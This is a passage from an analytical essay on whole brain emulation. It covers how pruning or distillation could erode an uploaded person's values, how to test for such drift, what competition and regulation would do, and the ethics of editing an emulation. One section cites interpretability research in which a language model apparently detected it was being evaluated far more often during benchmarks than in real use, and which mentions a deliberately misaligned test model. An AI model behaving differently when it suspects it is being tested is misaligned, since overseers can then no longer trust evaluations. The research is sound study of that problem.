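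Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values across copies is harder to achieve and has more drawbacks than Shulman assumes. A developer can't copy a mind's values into every part of a large system as if they were a small file. In nature and in human organisations, values are well integrated within one brain or a small team, but much less so within a species or a nation. Starting every copy from one template would also slow innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things and may be impossible to merge again, and a template that is good on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already made people fairly loyal to their teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

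He adds that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits. An emulation could agree before its creation that it will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Such contracts would favour people who accept these terms peacefully, but that is a much weaker requirement than devotion to a group.

Hanson's argument about the size of these groups is stronger. Shulman's account doesn't show that they would grow to cover a whole civilisation, and Hanson grants only that copies of one intensely trained worker would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. But their views on values are closer than they appear, because in both accounts developers fill the economy with copies of people who don't mind ending on schedule. That attitude may be quite compatible with kindness, but it could also make someone careless about the deaths of people who have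 no copies.

### Editing Emma into good conduct

Picking the best of 100 copies in each of ten rounds would mean discarding 990, many of them confused or in distress. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad examine the ethics of this kind of development in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, using a hypothetical emulation named Emma.

A fictional company called OpenMind builds Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers instead of copying one person. At first she barely functions, so the company adjusts her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she resembles someone dreaming or psychotic, and after about another million she can think coherently. OpenMind then works on her values. When she makes an undesirable choice, it erases her memory, changes her parameters and tests her again. An automated process also induces stress or fear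 whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. By the end she holds her new values deeply and feels that they are her own.

Present hardware could not come close to running the amount of experience in the story. One stage fits ten million years of experience into just under two calendar years, which would take about a million copies running at once at five times human speed. But the moral objections would apply even to a single copy treated this way for a few years.

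Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which OpenMind wrongs Emma, including destroying earlier versions of her, making her suffer, brainwashing her and deliberately limiting her abilities. They reject the possible defence that her life is good on the whole and that she would not have existed otherwise, because giving someone pleasure doesn't cancel a wrong done to them, and a happy later copy doesn't compensate a miserable earlier one. They also argue that editing Emma until she consents wouldn't help, because she can't have consented to the editing that produced her consent. In their view, the burden would be on OpenMind to justify what it does even if there were only a 1% chance that Emma matters morally as much as a human does.

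An emulation of a particular person would be a somewhat easier case, because there is an original to restore. Suppose pruning turns a generous man's copy callous. Putting back the missing connections is closer to medicine than to brainwashing, and the man could have agreed to it before his scan, but it gives up the savings from pruning. Editing the pruned copy until it acts generously would be cheaper. However, the developer would then be training it to behave well by whatever mechanism worked, much as OpenMind trains Emma, and the copy might end up giving money away because it has become afraid not to.

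The copy might also reasonably object that it has lived with its present character for months and doesn't want another, whatever the man agreed to before his scan. OpenMind avoids such arguments by giving Emma a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. That makes her easier to manage, but people's values include the ability to question them, and an emulation that can't has lost something the copying was supposed to preserve.

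## Testing whether a cheaper emulation still has the same values

A developer who has pruned, frozen or edited an emulation needs a way to find out what the change did to it. Linssen and Koene propose giving the emulation a large battery of tests and judging it by how closely its results match the original person's, rather than by how high it scores. An emulation of a dyslexic person, for example, should also be dyslexic.

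### From spikes to social behaviour

Some tests compare activity inside the network. They measure how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which neurons fire together and how the network responds to stimulation. These tests would catch the false synchrony that long time steps cause. But nobody can yet say in general what a pattern of spikes means, so an engineer who found slightly weaker correlations between two areas wouldn't know whether the difference mattered to the person.

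Most of the others are tests that psychologists already give to people. Mazes and mental rotation test spatial skill. In the N-back task, which tests working memory, the person says whether each item matches the one shown N items earlier. Other tests cover planning, language, dexterity and professional skill, and personal questions check for particular memories. Linssen and Koene discuss mystical experiences at greater length than tests of social understanding and prosocial behaviour, which they mention in a single sentence.

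Even a comprehensive battery of tests has been called "necessary, but not sufficient". There is no agreed set of tests or passing score, and it is unclear which tests overlap or what is missing. Koene told Muehlhauser in 2014 that no copy is infinitely precise, so somebody has to decide what counts as satisfactory. A copy that has lost the person's memories clearly fails, but one that passes every test may still differ in a way nobody thought to test.

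The field is far from having such a battery. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among its main problems, but they offer a scale for what a model should reproduce, which runs up to a complete personality, sensible behaviour in unfamiliar situations and learning over years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds them strong on connectivity, with little validation of behaviour.

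### Measuring values in people

Psychology has more direct measures of values than the ones in this battery. According to *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, the best validated theory of values is Shalom Schwartz's, which sorts people's guiding goals into ten basic values such as benevolence, security and power. *Research on value development in the school context* explains that these values form a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. This pattern could help test a copy even without the original's scores, since a copy that ranked conflicting values highest would be unusual for a human.

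Asking people about their values is a weak test because they can know the right answer without caring about it. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review, describes a comparison of 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups still knew the moral rules, but the patients with frontotemporal dementia did worse only when a judgement had to be quick and emotional. An emulation with similar damage could probably still answer a values questionnaire well.

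An emulation's assurance that it hasn't changed would be weak evidence that it hasn't. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) quotes a respondent who notes that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. An unfaithful one might be too, so an emulation's enthusiasm would not show whether it was faithful.

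Moral dilemmas do better. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients were readier than healthy people to approve of personally harming someone for the greater good, even in cases that involve little moral conflict. But healthy people don't answer dilemmas consistently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which one death would save five, and asked again about a week later. People gave a different rating 49% of the time, and 14% of the time they switched from approving to disapproving or the reverse. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their survey of earlier work shows that other measures of morality are about as unstable:

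| Measure | Correlation between first and second test |
|---|---|
| Moral Judgment Interview | 0.44 |
| Sociomoral Reflection Measure, short form | 0.72 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, first study | 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the scale |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, second study | 0.46 to 0.75, depending on the scale |

Only 8% of people reversed their judgement about the transplant case, compared with 20% for the least stable of the six dilemmas. A copy that changes its mind about a case like the transplant is therefore more concerning than one that changes its mind about a dilemma where people do so more often.

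Attitude surveys have a different problem, which is that a good imitation can nearly pass them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts and survey answers, and had it respond as each person would. On questions it had not seen answered, it matched the person 72.8% of the time. The people matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. If a program with no access to anyone's brain can do this well, a similar score from an emulation would be weak evidence that its makers had copied the brain properly.

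The same model did badly at games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Its average error was 0.29, compared with 0.21 for people repeating the games. A model given only basic facts such as age and politics did no worse, at 0.27. Both models erred towards the choices that earn the most. Choices with something at stake therefore seem to test an emulation better than its opinions do. These could be games like the ones above, or choices between money and a stranger's electric shocks, as in the citalopram experiment.

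People who knew the original could also judge the copy. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, studied what makes patients with three degenerative diseases no longer seem like themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, the researchers recruited 248 relatives of such patients. Damage to the moral faculty mattered most, and memory loss had no measurable effect. So relatives are sensitive to moral change, which is what this test needs to detect. But the relatives in the study had lived with these illnesses, whereas a developer might allow relatives only an afternoon with the copy. Relatives would also be poor judges of how the copy treats strangers.

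### The original is no longer there

Because scanning destroys the brain, the original can only take the tests beforehand, perhaps while seriously ill. Suppose a woman answers a hundred dilemmas before her scan and her emulation answers them afterwards. If she is like the people in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, about 14 changed answers would be normal, and only more than 20 would look suspicious. A copy whose moral views had shifted a little could easily stay below that.

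Uploading also changes a person's life. Linssen and Koene expect personality, desires and goals to shift simply because the person no longer has a biological body. This is plausible, since *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists physical decline and life events such as becoming a parent among the things that can change an adult's values. If the emulated woman is less patient than she used to be, the cause might be the pruning or learning that she is now a computer program.

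Slow drift is harder still to test for, because researchers don't know how much people's values normally drift. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which uses 18 years of German survey data, calls the existing evidence on stability after young adulthood scarce and largely inconclusive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says the hardest thing to validate is how a person's views would develop over long reflection.

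A developer can also spoil a good test by using it during development. If engineers adjust a pruned emulation until its answers to those hundred dilemmas match the woman's, the match is no longer good evidence of how it would answer the next hundred. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) recommends judging a model of a person's behaviour only on disturbances that its makers didn't use to fit it. It adds that even then a structurally wrong model can look equivalent if the disturbances cover a narrow range, much as lobster circuits with different connections produce the same rhythm. Somebody other than the developer should therefore choose a wide range of test situations.

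### Two versions from one saved state

Emulations allow an experiment that is impossible with people. Engineers can save an emulation's state, load it into both the cheaper version and an unpruned, high-precision reference version, and put both through the same events. Both versions have been uploaded and have the same memories and recent experiences, so none of these can explain a difference between them. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon suggested testing and retesting an emulation in this way, but acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it.

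The method works better for some simplifications than others. It is easy to round a saved state to fewer digits or remove the deleted synapses from it. Converting five voltages per neuron into one may itself introduce errors. A distilled network has no neurons to load the state into, so engineers could only give it the same inputs.

The reference behaves differently from run to run if its noise differs, so engineers have to distinguish the effects of damage from chance variation. In the earlier example, a woman lends money to an unreliable friend seven times in ten. Two runs of the reference would make different choices 42% of the time. A damaged version that always lent the money would differ from the reference only 30% of the time, so counting differences would make it look more faithful than a second run of the reference.

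Running each version twice solves this. Let $d_{RC}$ be the rate at which the reference and the cheap version disagree, and $d_{RR}$ and $d_{CC}$ the rates at which each disagrees with itself. If their probabilities of saying yes are $p_R$ and $p_C$, then

$$d_{RC}-\tfrac12\,(d_{RR}+d_{CC})=(p_R-p_C)^2$$

For the version that always lends, this gives $0.30-\tfrac12(0.42+0)=0.09$, which is the square of the true difference of 0.3. Because the result is a square, engineers can average it over many questions without changes in opposite directions cancelling out. The average would still detect a copy that had become softer on friends and harder on strangers, even if its overall leniency were the same.

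Compressing a language model can change many of its answers while barely changing its overall accuracy. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study by Dutta and colleagues in which storing a model's numbers less precisely switched 5 to 13.6% of its answers between right and wrong, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. It also cites a study by Hua and colleagues in which low-confidence answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that 6 to 21% of previously unbiased answers became biased when models kept only 3 bits per number, and that standard measures of quality didn't detect the change. If emulations behave similarly, the first damage will appear in hard cases, where engineers can learn the least from a single answer.

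When the two versions differ, engineers can look for the cause by reversing the simplifications one at a time. Linssen and Koene note that software could replace all neurons of one type with a more detailed or less detailed model. It could do this even in a single region and while the emulation is running.

A serious limit of the comparison is that it can't detect what the reference itself has already lost. The reference in the $80,000 estimate has no neuromodulation. If that omission had made the woman colder, both versions would be equally cold, and the test would find no difference. To find faults that both versions share, the developer must again rely on old test scores and the opinions of relatives.

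### What it costs to rule out rare failures

Suppose that the cheap version might occasionally do something terrible that the reference would not. If it does so in a fraction $f$ of trials, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If there are no failures in 3,000 trials, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If each trial lasts an hour, running the reference emulation at $80,000 an hour costs $240 million. Testing a cheaper version with half the synapses at half the cost would add $120 million.

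The developer could spend less by running the reference at five times human speed, where an hour of experience costs $16,000. That cuts the reference's bill to $48 million. Five-minute trials at human speed would cost $20 million but leave little time for a temptation or a quarrel to develop. The developer could also run the cheap version alone and bring in the reference only when something alarming happens, to check whether the original would have done the same. That is sensible for cruelty or theft, but it would miss failures to act, such as not comforting someone whom the woman would have comforted.

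A failure rate of 0.1% an hour is not very safe. At that rate, a copy that works 2,000 hours a year could fail twice a year, and a thousand copies could fail 2,000 times. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials, which would cost $240 billion for the reference. The limit also applies only to situations like the ones tested. Three thousand versions of the same office dispute are closer to one trial than to 3,000, and none of them shows what the copy would do with power over its own makers.

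Changes in ordinary behaviour are cheaper to find if they are large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p$ to $q$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]}{(p-q)^2}$$

runs. A fall from lending seven times in ten to four times in ten takes about 40 runs. With ten-minute conversations, that costs about half a million dollars on the reference. A fall from 70% to 65% takes about 1,370 runs and $18 million, for one question about one friend.

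Slow drift is the most expensive to test for. One run of each version isn't enough, because even two faithful copies would diverge over three years. Ten runs of the reference, each covering three years of experience at five times human speed, would take seven months and cost about $4.2 billion. Engineers could get an earlier warning by comparing the two versions' connections after a week, which costs about $13 million on the reference at human speed. This comparison might reveal a consistent bias long before it affected behaviour, but the engineers would still have to guess whether the bias would ever affect the woman's values.

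### Reading the activity directly

Because testing is so expensive, it would help to look inside the emulation and see what it wants. Researchers are beginning to do this with language models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning the internal activity of its model Claude into text. The method trains two copies of the model, one to describe a piece of activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from the description (Dubach, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, 2026). The descriptions suggested that the model detected it was being evaluated in 26% of transcripts from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Tests of an emulation could face the same problem, since people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

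*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the method helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Dubach puts the agents' success rate at only 12 to 15%, though that is four to five times the rate with earlier methods. He also notes that the descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because the training began with examples written in that style.

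Nobody has an emulation to try this on. In principle, an emulation's makers could record every neuron, which no one can do in a living brain, and train a language model to describe the recordings. Linssen and Koene worry about privacy because outsiders might be able to read an emulated person's memories. The 2026 memo is right that language models are currently easier to inspect. But with a success rate of 12 to 15%, developers of language models would often miss bad values too.

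Simplifying an emulation removes too little to make it much easier to interpret. After a developer deletes 54% of the synapses, 78 trillion remain. Even for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 117 million parameters, researchers have worked out only some of the circuits in detail.

Pruning can stop one of those circuits from working properly while leaving all its components in place, so anyone who only checked for the components would think it was intact. The circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" with the right name, Mary. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 in several ways and examined the circuit. When they removed 30% of the neurons outside it, chosen by the size of their weights, all 26 of its components remained. But the components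 that copy the name now picked the wrong person, and accuracy on such sentences fell from 94.8% to 17.7%.

This version scored better on the usual overall measure of how well a model predicts text than one that did better on the names. Its score was still more than six times worse than the original model's, so nobody would have thought the pruning harmless, and a direct test with names revealed the fault immediately. The study therefore supports testing the specific behaviour one cares about more than it supports relying on inspection. It used only one small model, which was not retrained after the pruning.

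How easily engineers could read a simplified emulation would depend on how it was simplified. Suppose engineers have found a pattern of activity in the reference emulation that accompanies the woman's guilt. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) looked for a comparable pattern that accompanies refusing a request in language models. Pruning usually changed where in the model the pattern arose, but rounding the model's numbers did not. If the same is true of emulations, a guilt detector would keep working after rounding, but engineers would have to refit it after pruning. Freezing the emulation's connections would help, because a detector can become less accurate as the emulation learns.

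The student produced by distillation is an ordinary artificial network, so researchers could use the tools they already have for language models, and might find it easier to interpret than the emulation it came from. But neuroscientists' knowledge of what each brain region does would no longer apply. If researchers found something in the student that looked like guilt, they would have no brain area to compare it with, and would have to test whether it restrained the student as guilt restrained the woman.

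## Whether competition would favour the cheaper, less human versions

A developer who tests an emulation's values thoroughly could spend hundreds of millions of dollars and still miss rare failures. A rival who skips the tests, or simplifies the model further, can charge less. If this happens again and again, competition could wear away the values that the copy was meant to keep:

1. A faithful emulation costs far more to run than its rivals, which include simplified emulations and ordinary AI.
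2. Developers with cheaper versions win the customers.
3. Customers pay for work, and they can't see whether the worker's values have survived.
4. Developers therefore keep removing whatever doesn't affect the work, and fidelity falls.

The conclusion follows if the steps are true, but the first and third depend on who the rivals and the customers are.

### Uploads that outsource themselves

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes an extreme version of this process, in which engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload could then buy arithmetic from a specialist company instead of doing its own, and later hire a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to run its life. More efficient uploads would outcompete those that kept doing these things themselves. The economy might end up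 full of intelligent machinery with nobody conscious left to benefit from it. In a second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but humour, love, games and friendship have disappeared because endless dull work pays better.

The pressure comes from copying. Average incomes have risen because economies grew faster than populations, and people can only have children slowly. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double in days, which no economy could match. Wages would then fall until they barely covered the cost of the hardware. If a copy with fidelity $f$ costs $c(f)$ an hour to run and does $y(f)$ units of work, the price of a unit of work falls to

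$$w=\min_f\frac{c(f)}{y(f)}$$

A copy that costs more per unit of work than the market pays for that work can't cover the cost of its hardware. So if simulating a detail of the brain adds 10% to the running cost, that detail will survive only if it raises output by at least 10%.

Some values would survive competition. Employers spend less on supervising honest workers, so they may pay more for them. The values most at risk are those that nobody pays for, such as kindness to people who have nothing to offer in return.

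Bostrom uses both scenarios to show that we can't rely on evolution to keep producing things we value, not to predict what will happen. He grants that modules might work well only if engineers tailor them to one another, in which case minds of roughly human size could remain the most efficient. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of a chapter in his later book, also leaves open whether emulations would be happy working all the time, since happiness might help them work harder. Humane uploads could lose the competition without dying out, if their numbers held steady while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing.

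### Economic parity

In *The Economic Parity Challenge*, a talk at Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Cannell (2023) said that for emulations to be used as workers, their total cost must be no higher than that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He counted the cost of scanning and imaging the brain as well as running the copy, but concentrated on imaging. Running costs would matter more for a large workforce. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging a human brain would cost about $4 billion with optimised microscopes. Running a hundred unpruned copies would cost that much in three weeks.

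The memo compares an emulation with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. At human speed, an unpruned copy costs $80,000 an hour, 400 times as much. Pruning about half of the synapses reduces this to $40,000, and running the pruned copy at up to five times human speed reduces the cost of each hour it experiences to between $8,000 and $40,000, still 40 to 200 times the professional's price. Pruning alone can't bring the cost down to $200, because the neurons' arithmetic would occupy about 2,300 chips at human speed, which would cost about $4,600 per hour of experience even if synapses cost nothing. To reach $200 on the same hardware, a developer would need riskier savings, such as much simpler neurons or distillation. A distilled network might cost about $30 an hour, based on Carlsmith's estimate of the computing a brain's abilities require.

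Cheaper hardware might close the gap with human pay without any simplification. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the cost of compute. If they are comparing exponential rates, compute gets about a third cheaper each year. At that pace, the unpruned emulation would cost $200 an hour after about 14 years. Human emulation is probably decades away, so by the time it arrives, a faithful copy might cost no more than the living person. Reaching that price could also take much longer, because the main cost is memory, which newer chips don't seem to have made cheaper.

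But AI would be far ahead by then. If both trends continued, the price gap between AI and an emulation of fixed design would widen more than eightfold every year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the fall in AI prices at about 47% a quarter since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, and cites estimates of 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold for two mathematics tests. None of these rates is likely to last for decades, but the gap is already enormous. At the prices in the memo, an AI model can write a 2,000-word document for 3 to 9 cents. An emulation would need several hours to write it and would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run. The 40,000 chips that hold one unpruned emulation could instead run 2,500 to 5,000 copies of a leading AI model.

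A developer who deletes half of an emulation's synapses and halves its price would still win no customers from a rival that charges a few cents. The first step of the argument is therefore true, but such a large price gap weakens the second, because only drastic simplification could make an emulation competitive.

### Work that needs a real human

According to the memo, even drastic simplification probably wouldn't be enough to make emulations competitive with AI. Brains evolved under severe physical limits and spend much of their computation on things unrelated to abstract thought. A distilled copy that still thinks like a person would inherit some of this inefficiency, whereas AI developers can design a system specifically for the task. Emulations would then be valuable only for work that specifically needs a human.

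The best reply to the competition argument is that if emulations can't compete for ordinary work, nobody has a commercial reason to degrade them for it. In the market that remains, an emulation that had lost the person's values would be worthless.

The memo lists four things that might set an emulation apart from other AI: it is a specific person, it has human values, its abilities have known limits, and people may trust it for social or political reasons. The memo dismisses the last two because engineers could build limits into an AI more easily, and living people with AI tools can oversee important decisions if the public wants humans to do so.

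That leaves few buyers, but some of them might pay a great deal. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan to upload AI alignment researchers and run them faster, in the hope that they would be more trustworthy than a language model. Cannell also suggests that expensive uploads could be worthwhile as an upfront investment in making AGI behave as intended. Some people would buy an emulation of themselves to go on living. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI company Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, enough to run more than 50 unpruned emulations.

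Emulations would compete with living people even in this market. A patient who wants a human therapist can already hire one for far less than $80,000 an hour. An emulation has an advantage only if the buyer needs someone who has died, or needs the same person to work in several places at once or at several times normal speed.

### Whether the buyers could tell

The reply works only if buyers who need a real human can tell when they haven't got one. People who upload themselves would struggle to check, because the scan kills them. The copy can complain, but it can't compare itself directly with the original, and an error that made it more easily satisfied would also make it less likely to complain.

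An AI company could afford more testing. The trials needed to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% would cost $240 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on computing each year. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would cost as much as Anthropic spends on computing in six years.

Buyers may also trust their own impressions too much. Epoch AI reports that American adults identified AI-generated images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, for models released since 2025. An image is easier to fake than a colleague, whom a buyer would know for months. But a developer who adjusts a copy until customers stop complaining is also improving an imitation, and customers may eventually be unable to tell it from the original.

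Suppose that an AI company would pay up to $100,000 an hour for a faithful copy of a researcher it trusts, but only $10,000 for one whose values may have changed. The faithful copy costs its developer $80,000 an hour to run, and a pruned one costs $40,000. If buyers can't tell them apart but know that a fraction $q$ of the copies on sale are faithful, the most they will pay is

$$10{,}000+90{,}000\,q$$

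Developers of faithful copies can cover their costs only if $q$ is at least 78%. If $q$ is lower, they leave the market, and buyers will then pay no more than $10,000. That doesn't cover the cost of a pruned copy, so the market disappears.

Buyers who know they can't judge fidelity would therefore end up with no emulations rather than bad ones. Buyers who wrongly think they can judge it are the greater danger, because they would go on paying full price and the developers who pruned the most would make the most money.

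Independent auditors could help. Bostrom suggests that future firms might inspect a mind directly and certify that it has the qualities its owner claims. Nobody yet knows how to do this for kindness, but an auditor with the original scan could check for pruning fairly easily by comparing the scan's connections with those in the running copy. This would catch a developer who deleted synapses to save money, but it would miss faults that were there from the start, such as a brain model that never included serotonin.

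Some buyers might want the copy changed. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* holds that a true emulation could modify itself to become more intelligent and then prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. A commenter in *How much would it cost and how useful would an upload be?* objects that after thousands of years of experience, uncorrected inaccuracies and a series of performance patches, such an emulation would be an "underperforming ASI [artificial superintelligence] but still hazardous". That is an exaggeration for a copy that lives for a few years at five times human speed. But the objection is partly right, because a safety team that wants a trustworthy researcher also wants a productive one, so it might accept the same edits as an ordinary employer.

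### Fidelity at different prices

Linssen and Koene consider a market in which uploaded people are the customers. Several companies host emulations and sell packages at different prices. The packages differ in which biological mechanisms the model includes, how fast it runs, how often the company backs it up and how secure it is against hackers. Competition could benefit customers, because companies would try to offer the highest fidelity at the lowest cost. Customers might also reasonably want different things, as people do with diets and vitamin supplements.

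Linssen and Koene expect speed to be one of the most obvious features for companies to compete on. A customer can check speed with a clock but has no comparable way to check whether the model handles dopamine properly. A company with a fixed budget may therefore spend it on speed.

People who buy cheap packages could also get stuck on them. Linssen and Koene warn that people who can't afford a high tier might have to live with mental or physical impairments, while those on high tiers would have an advantage in business and increase their lead. In a market where copying has driven wages down to the cost of hardware, someone on the lowest tier could never save enough to upgrade, and might not want to. Suppose a woman needs the better package to look after her brother properly, but moves to a cheaper one that happens to weaken her concern for him. She now has less reason to pay for the better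 one.

Because software can swap neuron models while an emulation runs, a company might also use simple neurons for routine work and detailed ones for important decisions. This could save money with less harm than permanent simplification, but someone would have to predict when the detail will matter. A clerk's honesty, for example, may matter most during routine work, when she finds that nobody is checking the accounts. Anything she learned while running on simple neurons would also stay with her when the detailed ones returned, including the effects of any faults in how she learned it.

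### Open competition, a halt or a legal minimum

How far fidelity falls depends on what emulations compete with, and governments can influence that.

| Policy | Main competitors | Pressure to simplify | What the policy needs in order to protect fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Ordinary AI | Weak, unless drastic simplification makes emulations competitive | Buyers who need a real human and can check that they have one |
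| A halt to other advanced AI | Other emulations and living people | Strong once emulations are cheap enough to replace workers | A halt that lasts long enough and also covers heavily simplified emulations |
| A legal minimum of fidelity | Other emulations that meet the minimum | Strong down to the minimum | Good tests, inspectors, and agreement between countries if emulations matter to the economy |

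Under open competition, there would probably be few emulations, and most might be fairly faithful. But the wider economy still wouldn't be humane, since AI would do most of the work. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not preserve humane minds. Less humane competitors could grow powerful enough to rob them or manipulate the law. The humane minds' values could change over generations. And many people might want such minds to exist but leave it to others to pay for them. If emulations did become competitive, this last problem would be severe, because one unpruned copy costs about $700 million a year.

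Emulations could do the most for safety if other advanced AI were halted, but that is also when competition could do them the most harm. Cheap AI would otherwise keep emulations out of ordinary work. Under a halt, a developer who made an emulation cheaper than a human professional could sell it to almost any employer, and every further simplification would bring in more customers, as in the original argument.

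Such a halt would also need a rule about which emulations it allows. A network distilled from an emulation is a trained AI system, and one that starts with a few emulated brain regions and fills the gaps by training is not much different. Developers could easily evade a halt that exempted anything its maker called an emulation. To exempt only faithful emulations, regulators would have to set a legal minimum of fidelity.

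The memo estimates a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would permit a halt to AI, which makes 1% for both. The halt would also have to last long enough to develop emulations. Even with AGI doing the intellectual work, the memo estimates 3 to 12 months to find out how neurons behave and change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice and another 2 to 4 months to scan a person. If governments stopped AI before it could do that work, the halt would have to last for decades. If they stopped it later, they would have to let researchers use AGI to build emulations while preventing companies from using it for ordinary work.

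A fragile halt would also encourage haste. Suppose emulations take 12 months to build and the halt has a constant chance of collapsing each month, with an expected length of 12 months. The chance that it lasts $t$ months is then $e^{-t/12}$, which is 37% for 12 months. If the team skips three months of tests on mice, its chance of finishing before the halt collapses rises to 47%. A team that believed the world depended on its success would find it hard not to skip the tests, even though they might reveal a fault in how the copies learn.

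A legal minimum of fidelity would address the problem most directly. Linssen and Koene propose minimums that could work like human rights for emulated people, along with a standard set of tests. They suggest the law could also give emulated people ownership of their hardware and make operators liable if long periods at low fidelity damage a copy. Ownership would prevent an operator from threatening to switch off a copy that refused a downgrade. Liability would work less well against slow drift, because the drift might take years to appear and by then the person entitled to sue might no longer object to it.

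Since there is no agreed test of whether an emulation has kept human values, the first laws would probably regulate how developers build emulations. They could forbid pruning, for example, or require a model of neuromodulation. Inspectors could check compliance without judging an emulation's character. But the rules would sometimes forbid harmless simplifications, and they would allow an emulation that had every required part but the wrong settings.

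Bostrom thinks taxes and subsidies would be more efficient than a ban, because people could still use less humane systems where those systems are most productive. A tax of $40,000 an hour would remove the advantage of pruning half of the synapses. A distilled network that costs $30 an hour would need a tax of almost $80,000 an hour, more than 2,600 times its running cost, which would effectively ban it.

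Competition from other countries could undermine national laws. Shulman argues that an economy run by emulations might double in size every few weeks, so a country with looser rules could soon overwhelm the rest, and others might drop their rules to keep up. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control the process. This is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. A single country that protected humane minds at the expense of output would fall behind, and might abandon its policy early because it could foresee this.

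Both arguments assume that emulations do most of the economy's work. If AI does it instead, a country gains little by allowing degraded emulations, and others could keep their minimum standards without a world government. A minimum-fidelity law is therefore easiest to maintain when emulations compete openly with cheap AI, but there would then be few emulations to protect. If other AI were halted, countries would have much more to gain by breaking the law.

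The law would also be hardest to enforce against the copies that differ most from the original. An unpruned emulation needs a data centre with 40,000 chips, which is difficult to hide, while a distilled network might run on 15. Inspectors would have a better chance of stopping distillation before it finished, because the developer first has to run a full emulation long enough to produce the training data. Once the distilled network existed, anyone who obtained a copy could run it without the emulation.
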